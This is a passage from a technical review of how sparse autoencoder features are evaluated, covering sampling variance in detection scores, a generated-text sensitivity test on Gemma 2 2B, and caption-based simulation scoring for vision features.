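In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of sampling methods, wider sampling raised the median detection score by 0.02. In van der Ben and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the average detection score varied by about that much between draws that used the same sampling method. Paulo and colleagues' medians are probably steadier, because they scored each feature on 200 passages, compared with about 20 in the Pythia experiment. Still, it takes several draws to confirm a difference that small.

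A fair test of reference samples would keep the scoring passages the same, change only the passages shown to the describing model, and repeat the comparison with several draws of each kind.

### Writing new text from the examples

A low score may also result from the feature itself. The examples may suggest a clear concept that the reader understands, but the feature may activate on only some of the inputs that fit it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this without using a description.

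To measure a feature's sensitivity, the researchers collect 15 examples, the ten strongest and five more sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each example consists of the active token and up to ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini reads the examples and writes ten new texts like them, which the researchers run through the network. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it activates.

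They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0, meaning none of the new texts activated them.

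These features would be hard to spot from their examples. Each has coherent examples and a description that helps a model recognise them. A detection test compares passages that activate the feature with passages that don't, and the inactive passages are usually chosen at random. If a feature activates on half of all mentions of watermelons, a random set of inactive passages will almost never include a mention it missed.

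Some generated texts may have failed to activate the feature because the language model misread the examples. To check this, annotators compared individual texts with a feature's examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The small difference is some evidence against misreading, though the sample is also small and at least one of the paper's authors helped with the annotation.

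Some zeros may still be false alarms. For three of the eight features, the generated texts may have begun with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before them. Ten texts is also a small sample. A feature that activates on a quarter of suitable texts would activate on none of the ten about 6% of the time.

The test covers only features that are fairly common and easy to illustrate with short passages. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. It would have excluded most features that depend on a distant word, like the neuron that needs an earlier "idae".

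High sensitivity isn't enough by itself either, because a feature that activates on every text would score 1, whatever its examples suggested. The test also needs a measure such as purity, or a set of contrast examples, to check whether the feature stays inactive when it should.

In a preliminary result, Tian and colleagues found that when they added an automatic description to the examples in the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general. A short label may therefore make a reader's understanding worse, even when the reader also sees the examples.

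Feature absorption can cause poor sensitivity. An SAE may learn one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, then leave the mathematics feature inactive when the algebra feature is active, because training rewards it for using few features at once. A reader who sees only passages that activate the mathematics feature can't tell that algebra is an exception. Showing generated texts that fail to activate the feature beside the examples that do could reveal the exception.

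Average sensitivity was also lower for larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The exclusions removed more features from the larger SAEs, so their averages cover a smaller and perhaps more favourable share of their features.

### Captions in place of pictures

Simulation is harder to apply to image features, because images have no words to attach the activations to. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, address this by turning the images into text. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and use a captioning model to describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.

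For each feature, the test uses the ten images with the highest average activation. A Gemma language model infers the concept from the captions and activations for five of them. The same model then uses captions for the other five and for five random images to predict the feature's activation in all 160 squares. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The experiments tested three types of SAE on three vision networks and three datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, shuffling the captions between squares lowered the average from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions did depend on the content of each square's caption.

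A small survey compared the model with people, using two features that seemed to represent branches and water. Across 14 images, the model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The model also predicted the activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 and 0.88 for the two features, compared with 0.51 and 0.63. The survey covered only two features, both easy to name, so it is weak evidence that the score tracks human understanding in general.

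A low score can result from the captions or the grid, even if the examples were good and the feature was interpretable. A caption for one grid square can't easily express that a strip of greenery lies on the horizon, so the vegetation neuron in ResNet-101 might look like a detector of green textures. The grid can also cut a small object in two. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions discard visual information and that the captioning model's errors affect the score.

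Choosing images by average activation also puts small concepts, such as red spots, at a disadvantage. The researchers didn't compare ways of choosing the five explanatory images, but their method would allow it, because those five could change while the ten scoring images stayed the same. They point out that recent models could process the images directly, which would remove the captions as a source of error.
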